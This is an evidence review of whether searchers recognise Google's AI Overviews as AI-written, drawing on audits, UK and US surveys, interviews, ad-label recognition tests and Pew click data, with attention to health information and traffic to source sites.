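# Whether people recognise AI-generated summaries in search results, and what follows for health information and source traffic

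## What an AI summary on a search results page is

An AI summary is a short answer, written by a language model, that a search engine shows on its results page, usually above the links. A language model is software trained on a very large body of text to produce new text, and this kind of software also runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ofcom's *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), a discussion paper from the UK communications regulator, distinguishes those chatbots from AI search summaries. People choose to open a chatbot, whereas search engines show summaries whether or not the searcher wanted one.

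Most of the research concerns Google's summaries, which the company calls AI Overviews. Google launched them in seven countries in 2024 and had extended them to 229 by 2025, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), an audit from Washington University in St. Louis. In July 2025 Google put the audience at more than 2 billion people. WrittenlyHub's *Google Redesigns Its Search Box and Merges AI Overviews with AI Mode*, a weaker secondary source, gives a newer figure of 2.5 billion a month in May 2026. Neither figure measures how often each person sees a summary or whether they realise what it is.

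### Who wrote what on the page

On the results page for a medical question, the advertisements appear under the word "Sponsored" and come from companies that paid for the place. They can appear above or below the AI Overview, according to Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews*. The ranked results are links to pages that other people published, and Google decides only their order. In *AI overviews have transformed Google search. Here's how they work*, Thomson, Nagappa and Weinbrand (2025) list some of the factors that affect this order: how current and complete a page is, whether trusted sites link to it, how well it fits what the searcher seems to want, and how fast it loads.

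An AI summary is a block of prose, with links nearby, that a language model composes from several web pages. It looks much the same as a featured snippet and occupies much the same spot above the ranked results, but a featured snippet is a passage that Google copies from one page. The people who wrote the summary's source pages neither wrote nor approved its wording.

AI-generated text has also begun to replace text copied from websites in parts of the results page that look the same as before. Google has long shown a box headed "People also ask", with related questions that open to reveal a short answer. The trade journalist Barry Schwartz reports in *Almost All People Also Ask Results Are Google AI Overviews* (2026) that AI wrote about 12% of those answers in the summer of 2025 and nearly all of them by September 2026. People who learned years ago that the box quotes websites are therefore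 now mistaken. Schwartz's *Google AI Overview Citation Cards With AI Summary Descriptions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 AI-written descriptions began to appear on source cards, the small panels beside an AI Overview that link to the pages it cites. A reader would expect those descriptions to be in the site's own words.

### How Google produces an AI Overview

Google says it shows an AI Overview only when the summary would add something beyond the ordinary results and it has high confidence in the summary's quality. It holds summaries back on topics it regards as sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing. Xu and colleagues point out that Google publishes neither the thresholds nor a list of the topics, so outsiders have to infer the rule from results. They sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They got an AI Overview on 26.6% of the health queries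 but only 7.5% of the political ones, which suggests that Google is less cautious about health than about politics.

Next, Google's systems retrieve web pages to work from, partly through what the company calls query fan-out, which turns one question into several related searches. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026), a Google vice president, describes it as a way to get deeper into the web. Fan-out may explain why 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited in the audit did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Readers will therefore often be wrong to assume that the summary condenses the links below it.

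A custom version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes the text from the retrieved pages, working with Google's ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot without web access relies only on its training. Google argues that giving the model documents to work from makes invention less likely, but the model can still misstate what a page contains.

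The last part of a summary is its list of citations. All 7,583 AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues captured cited at least one page. The median was eight pages, or eleven for health queries, and the maximum was 32. The citations are meant to let readers trace each claim to a page, but checking eleven links is a lot of work, and most of them are not visible when the search page loads.

### What the reader sees

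The clearest cue is the heading at the top of the box, which has the words "AI Overview" next to a small icon. Xu and colleagues' crawler, a program that loads pages automatically, found summaries by looking for that text and icon together. Longer summaries are cut off after a few lines, and the reader has to press "Show more" to see the rest.

The display of sources varies more between devices. The Pew Research Center study *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the page as it was in April 2025. A desktop screen showed up to three source cards on the right, with a "Show all" button for the others. A phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more". A phone user could therefore read the opening lines and leave without seeing any sources.

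Google redesigned much of its AI summaries during 2026. In early May it began putting more links directly beside the sentence or bullet point they relate to, and desktop users who hover over a link now see the name of the site or page. Later that month, Google's *A new era for AI Search* introduced a search box that grows as the user types and a way to ask follow-up questions from inside an AI Overview. These questions lead into AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which had passed a billion monthly users. But Goodwin's (2026) *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* reports that AI Mode still made up only 6.8% of searches in October data from the analytics firm Similarweb. According to 9to5Google, the "Show more" button, which used to expand the text, now leads to AI Mode as well.

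Google still shows ranked results, but lower on the page. *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (Schwartz, August 2026) describes summaries that expand automatically and push the results down the screen. *Google Expands Generative UI Beyond AI Mode Into AI Overviews* (Southern, August 2026) reports that some summaries contain custom layouts and interactive tools.

Even the basic cues came and went during the autumn. On 20 October the "AI Overview" heading was missing from some desktop summaries about films and television shows, but still appeared on the same summaries on a phone. Schwartz's *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (2026) treats this as a probable bug, since an earlier disappearance had been one. Nine days later an observer reported that the source cards had gone from desktop pages, but Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping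 Citations Cards From AI Overviews*, tried for over a day and could not reproduce it. By 17 November the cards were back, and all three were fully legible, whereas the lower ones had previously faded out (Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews With Unfaded Citation Cards*). Patel (2026), in *Google tests sticky citations in desktop AI Overviews*, noted that Google was also testing sources that stay on screen as the user scrolls and a line dividing the summary from the other results. Much of this evidence is screenshots from people who track Google professionally, and Google often shows a test to only some users. Two people who searched for the same thing in October may therefore have had quite different chances of recognising that a summary was AI-generated. Because the page has changed, a study from early 2025 tested people on a version that Google no longer shows.

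Thomson and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that only Google put AI summaries prominently on its main results page. Microsoft's Bing and the smaller engine DuckDuckGo kept the traditional list and offered AI answers through companion products, Copilot and Duck.ai. That account is eighteen months old, and Bing may well have changed since. They added that Google had no clear switch for turning the summaries off, so searchers who didn't want them had to click the "Web" tab or add "-ai" to the query each time.

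### Four kinds of awareness

Researchers who ask whether people "know" about AI summaries may mean any of four things, and the answers need not agree.

Noticing a summary means being aware that it is on the page. Someone looking for a familiar website may scroll past the box and later truthfully say they didn't see a summary. Recognising a summary means knowing that AI wrote it. A person can read the box closely and still mistake it for a featured snippet or for text written by the hospital whose card appears beside it.

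Knowing which sources a summary draws on is different from knowing that a model wrote it. A reader might see the heading and understand that a model wrote the paragraph, but not realise that it relies on a forum thread and a shop selling vitamins. A reader could equally see the link to a national health service, correctly identify it as the source of the information, and wrongly believe that the health service wrote the sentences.

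Someone could notice the summary box, recognise the text as AI-generated, open every source, and still misjudge whether the summary changed their mind, because they cannot observe what they would have thought without it.

Each of these needs its own kind of evidence. A survey that asks people whether they have seen an AI summary measures noticing, recognition and memory together. To test recognition properly, a researcher has to show people a page and ask who wrote each part. Establishing influence requires comparing people who saw a summary with people who did not, because asking them cannot settle it. Xu and colleagues write that many users may not realise the answer is machine-generated, but this is a conjecture about recognition, since they measured Google's output and did not test searchers.

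### How often the summaries appear

Published estimates of the share of searches that produce an AI Overview range from about 14% to 96%. The range is wide partly because AI Overviews have become more common, and much of the remaining variation comes from differences in which searches were counted.

The Pew study is the best early baseline, because it used real searches by a panel recruited to represent US adults. Chapekis and colleagues recorded 68,879 distinct Google queries from the browsing of 900 people in March 2025, and found an AI Overview on about 18% of searches. They collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, so the panellists may not have seen exactly the same pages. In a US field experiment in January and February 2026, the share was 42%. The samples differ, so the gap is only a rough measure of growth, but commercial trackers show a similar rise. Search Engine Roundtable's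 *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026) gives Similarweb's figure as about 43% in July 2026, up from about 15%, and marketing-software firm Semrush's as about 48%.

By comparison, the 13.7% that Xu and colleagues found in March and April 2026 looks far too low. The reason is that they took their queries from Google's public list of trending searches, which are mostly short and about that day's events. Sport made up 51.4% of the queries. About four in ten were two words long, and two-word queries brought up an AI Overview only 3.4% of the time. The crawler also used a fresh browser with no search history, which may have lowered the count further. *Google AI Overviews Surpass 70% of Searches* (2026), by the marketing agency Xponent21, cites tracking data for July in which 70.48% of personalised US results had a summary, compared with 56.43% of non-personalised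 ones.

How often AI Overviews appear on health searches depends heavily on which queries are tested. In September 2026 they appeared on over 96% of the questions in a health benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. An earlier audit of baby-care and pregnancy searches, which Chapekis and colleagues cite, found them on 84%. The 26.6% from the trending list comes from only 278 health queries, which were included because they were popular that day. A medical question that someone types out is much more like the benchmark questions.

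All of these numbers may already be out of date. DemandSphere's *AI Overviews on branded queries tripled in September* (2026) tracked searches for brand names and found that the share showing an AI Overview rose from around 27% to 90.5% on 27 September, then stayed above 80%. In October, Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews now hit 88% of tracked commercial keywords, Semrush finds*, reported that Semrush had found them for 88% of a set of commercial search terms, and later that month Schwartz put the figure for searches in general at over 80%. The firms behind such counts sell tracking to marketers and choose their search terms accordingly, so the counts don't replace a representative panel. But the jump is large, and no academic study from before the autumn could have captured it.

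The phrasing of a query most directly affects who reads AI text. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview on 64.7% of queries that began with a question word and 9.5% of those that did not. The rate was 84.3% for "how" questions, 73.4% for "why" questions, and 47.9% for "who" questions, which often need only a name. Of 35 queries that began with "can", 34 produced an Overview. Longer queries also produced more Overviews among those that were not questions, with a rate of 9.9% for a single word and 38.7% for six words or more. The Pew data show the same pattern, and UCLA Anderson Review gives 57.9% for question queries and roughly 46% for queries of seven words or more.

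People who type full questions see more AI text than people who type keywords, even when they want to know the same thing. For example, a search for "can I take ibuprofen every day if I have high blood pressure" is much more likely to return an AI summary than a search for "ibuprofen dose". Xu and colleagues suggest that less experienced searchers may therefore see more AI summaries, because they tend to type natural questions while experienced users type a few keywords, but they did not test this. The keyword habit seems to be weakening. In the browsing data that UCLA Anderson Review cites, the fastest-growing queries were six to nine words long, and Google has since enlarged its search box for everyone.

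## What people say in interviews and surveys

The most direct evidence on recognition comes from 58 interviews that the research agency Thinks Insight & Strategy carried out in February and March 2025. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) commissioned them for an investigation into Google's search business. *Exploring consumers' search behaviours* (2025) reports that some interviewees brought up AI summaries themselves, as a recent addition to Google. When the interviewers asked the rest, about as many said they had never heard of or seen the summaries. A handful remembered seeing them but did not necessarily know that AI was involved.

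One young woman said she usually reads the summary if it is the first thing in the results, but "I didn't actually realise that it was AI". A young man first said he didn't think he had heard of AI summaries, but when the interviewer defined the term, he replied, "Oh yeah, yeah, I know those."

His answer makes the "never" answers harder to interpret. Some people may not have known the phrase, while others may never have been shown a summary, may have scrolled past one, or may have read one and taken it for an ordinary part of Google. The interview script gave the name first and explained it only to people who didn't know it. Thinks doesn't report how many people then changed their answer, as the young man did.

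The interviews drew on records and live searches as well as people's memories. In the days before the interview, the more frequent AI users recorded their screens and talked through what they were doing as they searched. The others filled in a form about their searches. During the interview, people shared their screens and thought aloud as they looked for a particular website, a product, a quiz answer and ideas for a day out. If someone used an AI summary, the interviewer could ask about it immediately. None of the set tasks was about health.

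Thinks warns that its results do not represent the UK population, and the interviews cannot show how common it is for people not to notice that a summary is AI-generated. The sample was also unusual because everyone in it had searched with an AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, at least twice a month for the previous two months. Seeing AI inside a search engine did not count, because recruiters wanted people who had chosen to use an assistant. Thinks classed 47 of the 58 participants as more confident with technology.

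The interviewees had sought out AI-written answers before and knew what they look like, yet some read one on Google without realising. People who have never used a chatbot probably do so more often, but this is an inference, because the interviews included no such people. Using ChatGPT may also lead people to think of AI as something in a separate app, which would make them worse at spotting it elsewhere. Interviewees usually regarded the summaries as part of the search engine, which is weak evidence for this explanation. A woman in the oldest age group called them "a general pointer before the actual search".

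Interviewees who knew about the summaries mostly liked them because they saved time, and some had learned to be careful. Millie, a healthcare worker in her thirties, noticed wrong answers when she used them for quiz questions at work. She now assumes any summary may contain mistakes and avoids them for work, though she still used one to read about Lent. Another woman had stopped using them to choose restaurants because they seemed to reflect only the last few reviews. Both women applied what they had learned from one bad summary to later ones. Someone who thinks a website wrote the text might well blame the website instead and trust the next summary as much as before.

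Ofcom commissioned a second set of interviews, introduced in *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* (2025). The polling company YouGov interviewed 24 UK internet users for 30 to 45 minutes each between 17 June and 3 July 2025. Beforehand, each person did five searches with their usual tools: one about health and wellbeing, one about money, one about the news and two on topics they chose themselves. Unlike in the CMA interviews, everyone could therefore talk about a health search they had just done.

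Ofcom mainly wanted to know which tools people prefer, why they choose them and what goes wrong. Its research questions did not include whether people can tell which text is AI-generated. YouGov also recruited only people who rated their digital confidence as medium, high or very high, which leaves out those most likely to be confused by a results page. YouGov's report on the interviews (2025) adds that the researchers often could not tell whether a chatbot had looked up an answer online or produced it from its training alone, because people described their searches too vaguely.

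### How many people say they see the summaries

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports a survey of 4,000 UK internet users for the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of four regulators that includes the CMA and Ofcom. A third of the sample answered detailed questions about search summaries. YouGov polled British adults a month later. In the United States, the polling firm Morning Consult (2025) asked adults whether they refer to the summaries. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* has the best American sample, because Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* reports a newer Pew survey.

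| Survey | Country and date | Sample | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks Insight & Strategy | UK, January 2025 | 1,329 | Reading them | 5% always, 39% sometimes, 14% never |
| YouGov | Britain, February 2025 | 2,001 | Seeing them | 53% often, 20% never |
| Morning Consult | US, published August 2025 | US adults | Referring to them | 58% do, including about 10% who consult nothing else |
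| Pew Research Center | US, August 2025 | 5,153 | Coming across them | 65% at least sometimes, 17% rarely or never, 13% unsure how often |
| Pew Research Center | US, February 2026 | US adults | Ever reading them | 60% do, 30% do not, 10% not sure |

The two Pew results do not show a decline, since people can come across a summary without reading it. The two British results are harder to reconcile. The share of people who never read summaries should be at least as large as the share who have never seen one, yet 20% told YouGov they had never seen one and only 14% told Thinks they never read them. Thinks had shown its respondents pictures of AI results on Google and Bing earlier in the questionnaire, which probably reminded some of them of summaries they had forgotten seeing.

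Answers differ widely by age. In Pew's 2025 survey, 62% of adults under 30 said they came across AI summaries often or extremely often, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. The gap by education was smaller, with 57% of college graduates and 38% of everyone else giving that answer. In 2026, Pew found that 72% of under-30s read the summaries and that people over 65 were the least likely to do so.

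Older people may get fewer AI summaries than younger people, perhaps because they search less often or type keywords instead of full questions. They may also see just as many but pay less attention to them, or read them without realising that AI is involved. Pew's question does not distinguish between these explanations.

Pew's browsing data give some reason to think that people under-report how often they see AI summaries. Chapekis and colleagues' counts for March 2025 work out at roughly 14 AI Overviews per person that month. Five months later, 30% of adults in the survey said they saw AI summaries rarely or never, or weren't sure how often. Many of them may have been right, because the number varies widely between heavy and light searchers, but some had probably seen summaries quite regularly without noticing.

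### What a definition does to the answers

Many people, like the young man in the CMA interviews, don't know the phrase "AI summary", so pollsters have to explain it before asking whether people have seen one. Pew, for example, told its respondents what the feature was before asking how often they came across it. The explanation lets people answer the question, but respondents then know that the summaries are AI-generated, so their answers can't show whether they would have recognised this on their own.

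Suppose a woman has read the box at the top of Google for a year, believing that Google copies the text from websites. A pollster tells her that search engines now use AI to write short answers at the top of the page, and she truthfully says that she sees them often. She is counted in the 65%, although she learned that the text was AI-generated only seconds before answering. Without the pollster's explanation, she might have said that she had never seen an AI summary, despite having read them for a year.

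The explanation doesn't help everyone, either. Suppose a man has read the same box but thinks the health service linked beside it wrote the text. When he hears "AI", he thinks of ChatGPT, which he has never used, so he answers "never" without realising that he has read AI-generated text.

Because the 65% includes people like the woman and the 17% includes people like the man, these figures don't estimate how many Americans recognise AI summaries or how many rarely or never get one. Nobody knows how large either group is. The 13% who said they were unsure may have understood their own situation better than some who picked a frequency.

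### Trust and usefulness

Opinions of the summaries are lukewarm in the United States and Britain. Among Americans who had seen them, Pew Research Center found that 53% had at least some trust in the information but only 6% trusted it a lot, while 46% had little or none. One in five found the summaries extremely or very useful, and another 52% found them somewhat useful. Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers. In Britain, YouGov found that 42% considered them trustworthy and 35% did not. Younger people were more favourable in both surveys. YouGov also found that 18% wanted more of the summaries and 38% wanted fewer, but Google has since increased their use.

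People are also more wary when more is at stake. Thinks asked people which kinds of search they would consider using a summary for. Recipes came first with 53%, while 27% chose health and lifestyle support and 19% chose financial information. People were reporting their intentions, and they may behave differently when a summary appears.

Among people who don't always read the summaries, a third told Thinks that they didn't know whether they could trust them, but only 11% had noticed inaccurate information. Distrust therefore does not seem to come mainly from catching errors. Thinks suggests that people worry because they feel unable to check what they read. In response to the same question, 18% said it isn't clear enough that the summaries use AI.

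All these figures measure trust in text that people knew was AI-generated, because the pollsters told them so before asking. The exposure figures have the same weakness, but it matters more here. On an actual results page, a reader who believes a hospital wrote the summary will presumably trust it as much as they trust the hospital. If that happens often, people rely on the summaries more than their answers suggest.

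Thinks found that 70% of all respondents considered the summaries helpful, as did 72% of those who had used them without being aware of the AI. It concludes that people still find the summaries useful when their views about AI don't affect the answer. But the respondents in the second group gave their opinion after a long series of questions about generative AI, one of which told them that search engines use it. Their views about AI could therefore have affected their answers, even if they were unaware of the AI when they searched.

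### People who say they do not use AI

Surveys of general AI use often miss search summaries. Ofcom surveyed 7,533 UK adults between September and November 2025 for its annual study of media habits. In *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), it reports that 54% use AI tools, giving ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini as examples. The other 46% could easily include people who never open a chatbot but read the AI summaries at the top of Google results every day.

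The consumer organisation Which? has a similar result from September 2025. In *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools*, 51% of 4,189 UK adults said they use AI tools to search. 24% did so at least a few times a week, while 82% used a traditional search engine that often. Which? asked about tools by name, so it too could count someone who only reads summaries as a non-user. Among people who didn't use ChatGPT, the most common reason, given by 40%, was that they don't use any AI. Most of them presumably use Google, so many must be wrong if reading AI-generated text counts as using AI. One non-user, who told Which? "I just don't trust the answers" and preferred to search trusted sources directly, may well have read AI summaries while searching for those sources.

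A later YouGov study of Great Britain supports the same conclusion. Podcasting Today's *AI becoming part of search but trust remains with traditional engines* reports that 85% of people who search online had used a search engine in the previous 30 days, while almost a third had used an AI assistant. People are therefore more likely to encounter AI text in a search engine than in an AI assistant.

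People's confidence is also a poor guide to what they can recognise. In Ofcom's survey, 89% of adults were confident online in general and 72% were confident that they could judge whether information was accurate. Ofcom then showed people a fake social media profile. Those aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to misjudge it, at 17%, although 74% of that age group use AI tools. A fake profile differs from an AI summary, but the result suggests that people who use a lot of technology may not recognise what is on the screen.

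### Asking people whether they knew

The Thinks survey of January 2025 came closest to measuring recognition because, unlike Pew's question, it separated noticing AI results from recognising them as AI. Every respondent saw a picture of an AI result on Google and another on Bing. They could say that they had seen such results and knew they used generative AI, that they had seen them but did not know this, or that they had not seen them.

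Thinks reports that 40% of UK consumers are "unconscious users" of generative AI, more than the 35% who use it knowingly. The 40%, the survey's best-known figure, combines two groups. Thinks first asked people whether they had ever used a generative AI tool, and 65% said no or weren't sure. Some of them, 15% of the whole sample, then said they had used a tool such as ChatGPT when they saw it in a list. Another 25% of the sample had used none of the listed tools but had seen AI results like those in the pictures they were shown.

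That 25% includes everyone in this group who had seen AI summaries in search results, whether or not they knew about the AI. Someone who knows that AI writes the box on Google might still say they have never used an AI tool, because they only read what Google showed them. Thinks would count them as an unconscious user, so the 25% doesn't measure how many people see AI summaries without knowing what they are.

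The 25% also leaves out some people who see the summaries without recognising them. Someone who uses ChatGPT every week but has never realised that Google's box is AI-generated would count as a conscious user, because they would have answered yes to the first question, even though they are like the interviewee who read the summaries without knowing. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 25%.

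Among people aged 55 and over, 43% were unconscious users and 15% were conscious users. Older people may well be worse at recognising AI summaries, but they are also less likely to have tried a chatbot, which alone makes them more likely to be counted as unconscious users.

Even the separate answers to the picture question would be only a rough measure. The question first tells people that some search engines now build generative AI into their results, then asks whether they knew. Some will say yes to avoid looking foolish, and others will sincerely believe they already knew. Almost half the sample had never heard of generative AI or could not explain what it was, so it is also unclear what people who said yes would be claiming to know.

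Thinks seems to have guarded against overclaiming elsewhere in the questionnaire. Its list of AI tools includes SynthEdna and Cognova, which look like names invented to catch people who claim to know every tool. The picture question had no such check. It could have included a picture of a featured snippet, which Google copies from a website. Anyone who said they knew the snippet was AI-generated would have shown that their other answers were unreliable.

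## Tests of whether people can identify what they see

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by showing people a results page, asking who wrote each part and scoring the answers. Nobody appears to have published a test like this for AI summaries. This is the main gap in the evidence, because it leaves unknown what share of searchers can recognise an AI summary.

### A question inside a larger experiment

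The closest thing to a test is a question in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed each of 2,004 American adults a mock results page about a debated health topic, such as raw milk or water fluoridation. For 1,608 of them, the page included a summary of about 100 words headed "AI Overview", either at the top or partway down the links. The other 396 saw only the links. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the summary changed people's opinions, but afterwards they also asked whether the page had contained an AI summary.

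In all, 387 people (19%) answered wrongly. Some had a summary on their page and said no, while others had only links and said yes. Four fifths of the participants had a summary, so if everyone had said yes without looking, 80% would have been right, compared with the 81% who were.

The total combines the two kinds of error, but the published reading times allow a rough estimate of each. People who missed the summary spent an average of 90.9 seconds on the page, and people who spotted it spent 101.0. The average for everyone shown a summary works out at 98.9 seconds, which implies that about 21% of them, or roughly 340 people, missed it. That leaves nearly 50 people who reported a summary that wasn't there, about 12% of those who saw only links. People therefore did better than chance. Most of those who missed the summary had spent over a minute on the page, so they hadn't simply clicked through.

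Xu, Dash and colleagues note that the heading was in fairly small type and that some people may have read the summary without realising that AI wrote it. One participant later messaged them to say they had answered no by mistake because they were concentrating on other things. The question can't show how many of the people who said no had read the summary without recognising it. The question mentioned AI, as the survey questions did, so some of the yes answers are doubtful too.

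Moving the summary from the top of the page to the middle made little difference. About 78% of people with the summary at the top said they had noticed and read it, compared with 73% of those with it in the middle, and the versions of the page did not differ significantly. But the researchers had told everyone to browse the page. Someone looking for a clinic's phone number would probably pay less attention to a box halfway down. The participants were also paid volunteers from a research website, and more than 60% had a degree, so the general public might do worse.

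Other experiments with AI summaries have measured things other than whether people recognise them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) describes an experiment with 4,927 American adults, but the researchers told participants whether AI had created the text, so they did not have to identify it themselves. Stuff (2025) reports that researchers at the business school HEC Montréal counted clicks and measured mental effort while people searched with and without an AI Overview.

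PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes a usability study that recorded how far people scrolled inside AI Overviews. It reports that 88% opened the full text but half got no further than 30% of the way down. It also gives an average depth of 75%, which is impossible if half stopped by 30%, unless some people scrolled past the end, so the figures need caution. Even accurate scrolling or eye-tracking data would show only that people looked at the overview, not who they thought had written it.

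A proper test would not be hard to run. Participants could look at a page with an advertisement, an AI summary, a featured snippet and ranked results, and mark the part that AI wrote. Researchers in Hamburg have been running similar tests with advertisements since 2013.

### Labelled advertisements

Advertisements are the best available comparison because, like AI summaries, they carry a small label and often appear above the ranked results. For Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), researchers showed UK search engine users a Google page for "walking boots" and asked why the top four links, all marked "Sponsored", were there. Only 51% correctly answered that the sole reason was that someone had paid. A quarter thought they were the most popular results, and almost as many thought they were the most relevant.

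By contrast, 82% of online adults were confident they could recognise advertising. Ofcom compared each person's confidence with their answer and found that four in ten search engine users were confident but wrong.

The scoring of the search test was fairly strict. Someone who noticed the word "Sponsored" but thought that relevance also played a part could have been marked wrong. In another test, Ofcom showed people an Instagram post in which David Beckham promoted a watch, and accepted any answer that gave payment as at least part of the reason. 76% were right. The posts and the links differ in other ways, but some people who failed the search test had probably seen the label and misunderstood it.

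Younger people did worse on the search test. Of those aged 16 to 24, 37% answered correctly, compared with 59% of over-65s, although the older group was less confident than average about recognising advertising. Just over half of the youngest group were confident but wrong.

The overall score has changed little since 2018, when it was 48%. It was 54% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Price (2026), in *Media audiences are engaged, but selective and skeptical*, gives 52% for Ofcom's next survey, in which 81% of people were confident. Price also gives 52% for 16-to-24-year-olds, which would be a rise of 15 points in a year. That may be an error or the result of a change in how Ofcom ran the survey, which makes comparisons with earlier years only indicative.

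The Hamburg study *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017) used a more demanding test. In December 2013, a representative sample of 1,000 German internet users saw five screenshots of Google pages. They had to mark every advertisement on three of them and every unpaid result on the other two.

| Page | What people had to mark | Everything correct |
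|---|---|---|
| Blurred page, with only the layout visible | Advertisements | 25.8% |
| Search about taxes | Advertisements | 35.0% |
| Search to buy glasses | Unpaid results | 19.0% |
| "Vivienne Westwood" | Advertisements | 15.8% |
| "Buy laptop" | Unpaid results | 7.6% |

Only 1.3% of participants got all five pages completely right. These scores overstate people's confusion, because missing one advertisement was enough to fail a page. On the taxes page, 66% marked only advertisements, though many of them missed some. Still, people often put results in the wrong category. On the glasses page, 28% marked at least one advertisement as an unpaid result, and only about 11% of people made no category mistakes across the five pages.

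People's ratings of their own skill did not predict their scores. When asked to grade themselves at searching with Google, 90.8% chose one of the top two grades out of six. On the taxes page, people who gave themselves the top grade scored 33.5%, and people who chose the third grade scored 33.3%. Knowledge of how Google works predicted scores better. Among people who knew that companies can pay for a place on the page, those who said that advertisements can be told apart from other results scored 47%, compared with 25% for those who said they can't be.

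In *Misplaced trust?*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) again used marking tasks, in early 2020, with 2,012 German internet users, about half of them on phones. This time they first explained that website owners can pay Google or design their pages to rank higher. They still concluded that users could not adequately evaluate search results, and found that people who knew less about search engines were more likely to trust Google. They contrast such findings with a European Commission survey in which 69% of people said it was clear which results were sponsored.

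A marking task can also show whether people's mistakes are linked to their behaviour. Lewandowski, Sünkler and Kerkmann (2021), in *Are Ads on Google Search Engine Results Pages Labeled Clearly Enough?*, compared people's marking scores with the results they chose on a page with advertisements and on the same page without them. Researchers could do the same with AI summaries to find out whether people who misidentify the author behave differently.

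### Whether the wording gives AI away

A reader who misses the heading might still suspect AI from the writing. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They showed 300 participants answers to medical questions, some written by doctors on an online healthcare platform and others by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. The participants could not effectively tell the AI answers from the doctors'.

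Participants also rated the AI's accurate answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors', and its inaccurate answers as roughly equal to the doctors'. Many said they would follow the inaccurate answers, including potentially harmful advice, or seek unnecessary medical attention. Readers may not notice mistakes in a health summary, so the mistakes are unlikely to alert them that AI wrote it.

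The experiment is more than two years old. Language models have improved since then, but people have also had more practice reading AI-generated text, so participants today might do better or worse. The experiment also tested replies to patients rather than summaries, which may be harder to identify because they are short and based on pages that people wrote.

If the wording of a summary barely shows that AI wrote it, readers depend almost entirely on the heading to recognise it. When Google's heading disappeared from some summaries in October 2026, people who didn't already know the format had very little else to identify them by.

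### How far the comparison with advertisements goes

Some of the reasons people misread advertisements also apply to AI summaries. Both have small labels that are easy to overlook, and both benefit from people's habit of trusting whatever comes first. Schultheiß and Lewandowski cite laboratory studies in which people chose the top results even when those were less relevant or less credible than results further down. Lewandowski and colleagues add that users often see Google as a source rather than a go-between. A person who attributes everything on the page to Google has little reason to ask who wrote one paragraph of it.

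People also need to know that a category exists before they can identify examples of it. On the taxes page, 37% of the Germans who knew that Google makes its money from advertising marked everything correctly, compared with 15% of those who said they didn't know how it makes money. Similarly, someone who has never heard that search engines write their own answers may read the words "AI Overview" without understanding them.

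People should find AI summaries easier to identify than search advertisements. In 2013 a Google advertisement had the same parts and colours as an unpaid result, and the label was one of the few things that set it apart. An AI summary is hard to mistake for a link, and the label "AI Overview" is plainer than "Sponsored" because it names AI directly.

But people can see that a box is different without knowing what it is. The laptop page in the Hamburg test included a box of Google Shopping products, which were unpaid results at the time. The box looked different from the links around it, yet only 31% of people correctly marked it as unpaid. With an AI summary, the most likely mistake is to take it for a featured snippet, and its contrast with the links below doesn't prevent that.

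Google's incentives also differ between adverts and AI summaries. Advertisers pay Google for each click, and Lewandowski and colleagues argue that this may tempt search engines to blur the line between paid and unpaid results. No advertiser gains if people fail to realise that AI wrote a summary, but Google might, because people say they are wary of AI. Ofcom found that 52% of adults who had heard of AI would be more likely to trust an article written by a person, while only 15% would be more likely to trust one written by AI. In September 2024, Android Authority (2024) reported that Google was testing AI-written answers at the top of its results without a clear AI label. The feature was separate from AI Overviews, and the test is not evidence that Google wanted to mislead people, but it means that clear labelling cannot be taken for granted.

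Overconfidence may be less of a problem with AI. Among adults who had heard of AI, 34% told Ofcom they were confident recognising AI-generated content online, compared with the 82% who were confident about advertising. Half of online adults who had heard of AI said they at least sometimes consider whether AI made what they are looking at, up from 37% a year earlier. However, they may have been thinking of fake pictures and videos, and people who check those for signs of AI may not think to question a paragraph on Google.

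The advertisement tests suggest that a large minority of people probably misidentify AI summaries, but advertisements and summaries differ too much to use Ofcom's 51% as an estimate. The tests also give a reason to doubt that older people are the worst at recognising summaries, which the surveys seem to suggest. Over-65s did better than the youngest adults with sponsored links but worse with fake social media profiles, and only a test with AI summaries could show which pattern applies.

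## Records of what searchers click

Surveys and tests depend on what people say, while browsing records come from software that logs each page as someone opens it. These records show what people did, but not whether they recognised the summaries as AI-generated.

The best records come from Pew's panel of 900 US adults, who installed an app that recorded the address and time of every page they opened on a tracked device. In March 2025 they visited Google results pages 91,121 times, and 12,593 of their 68,879 different searches produced an AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the next address in each log to work out what the person did after seeing the results.

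| What the person did next | Page with an AI Overview | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a ranked result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the AI Overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

After about two thirds of all visits to a results page, people carried on searching Google or went to a site that the page didn't list.

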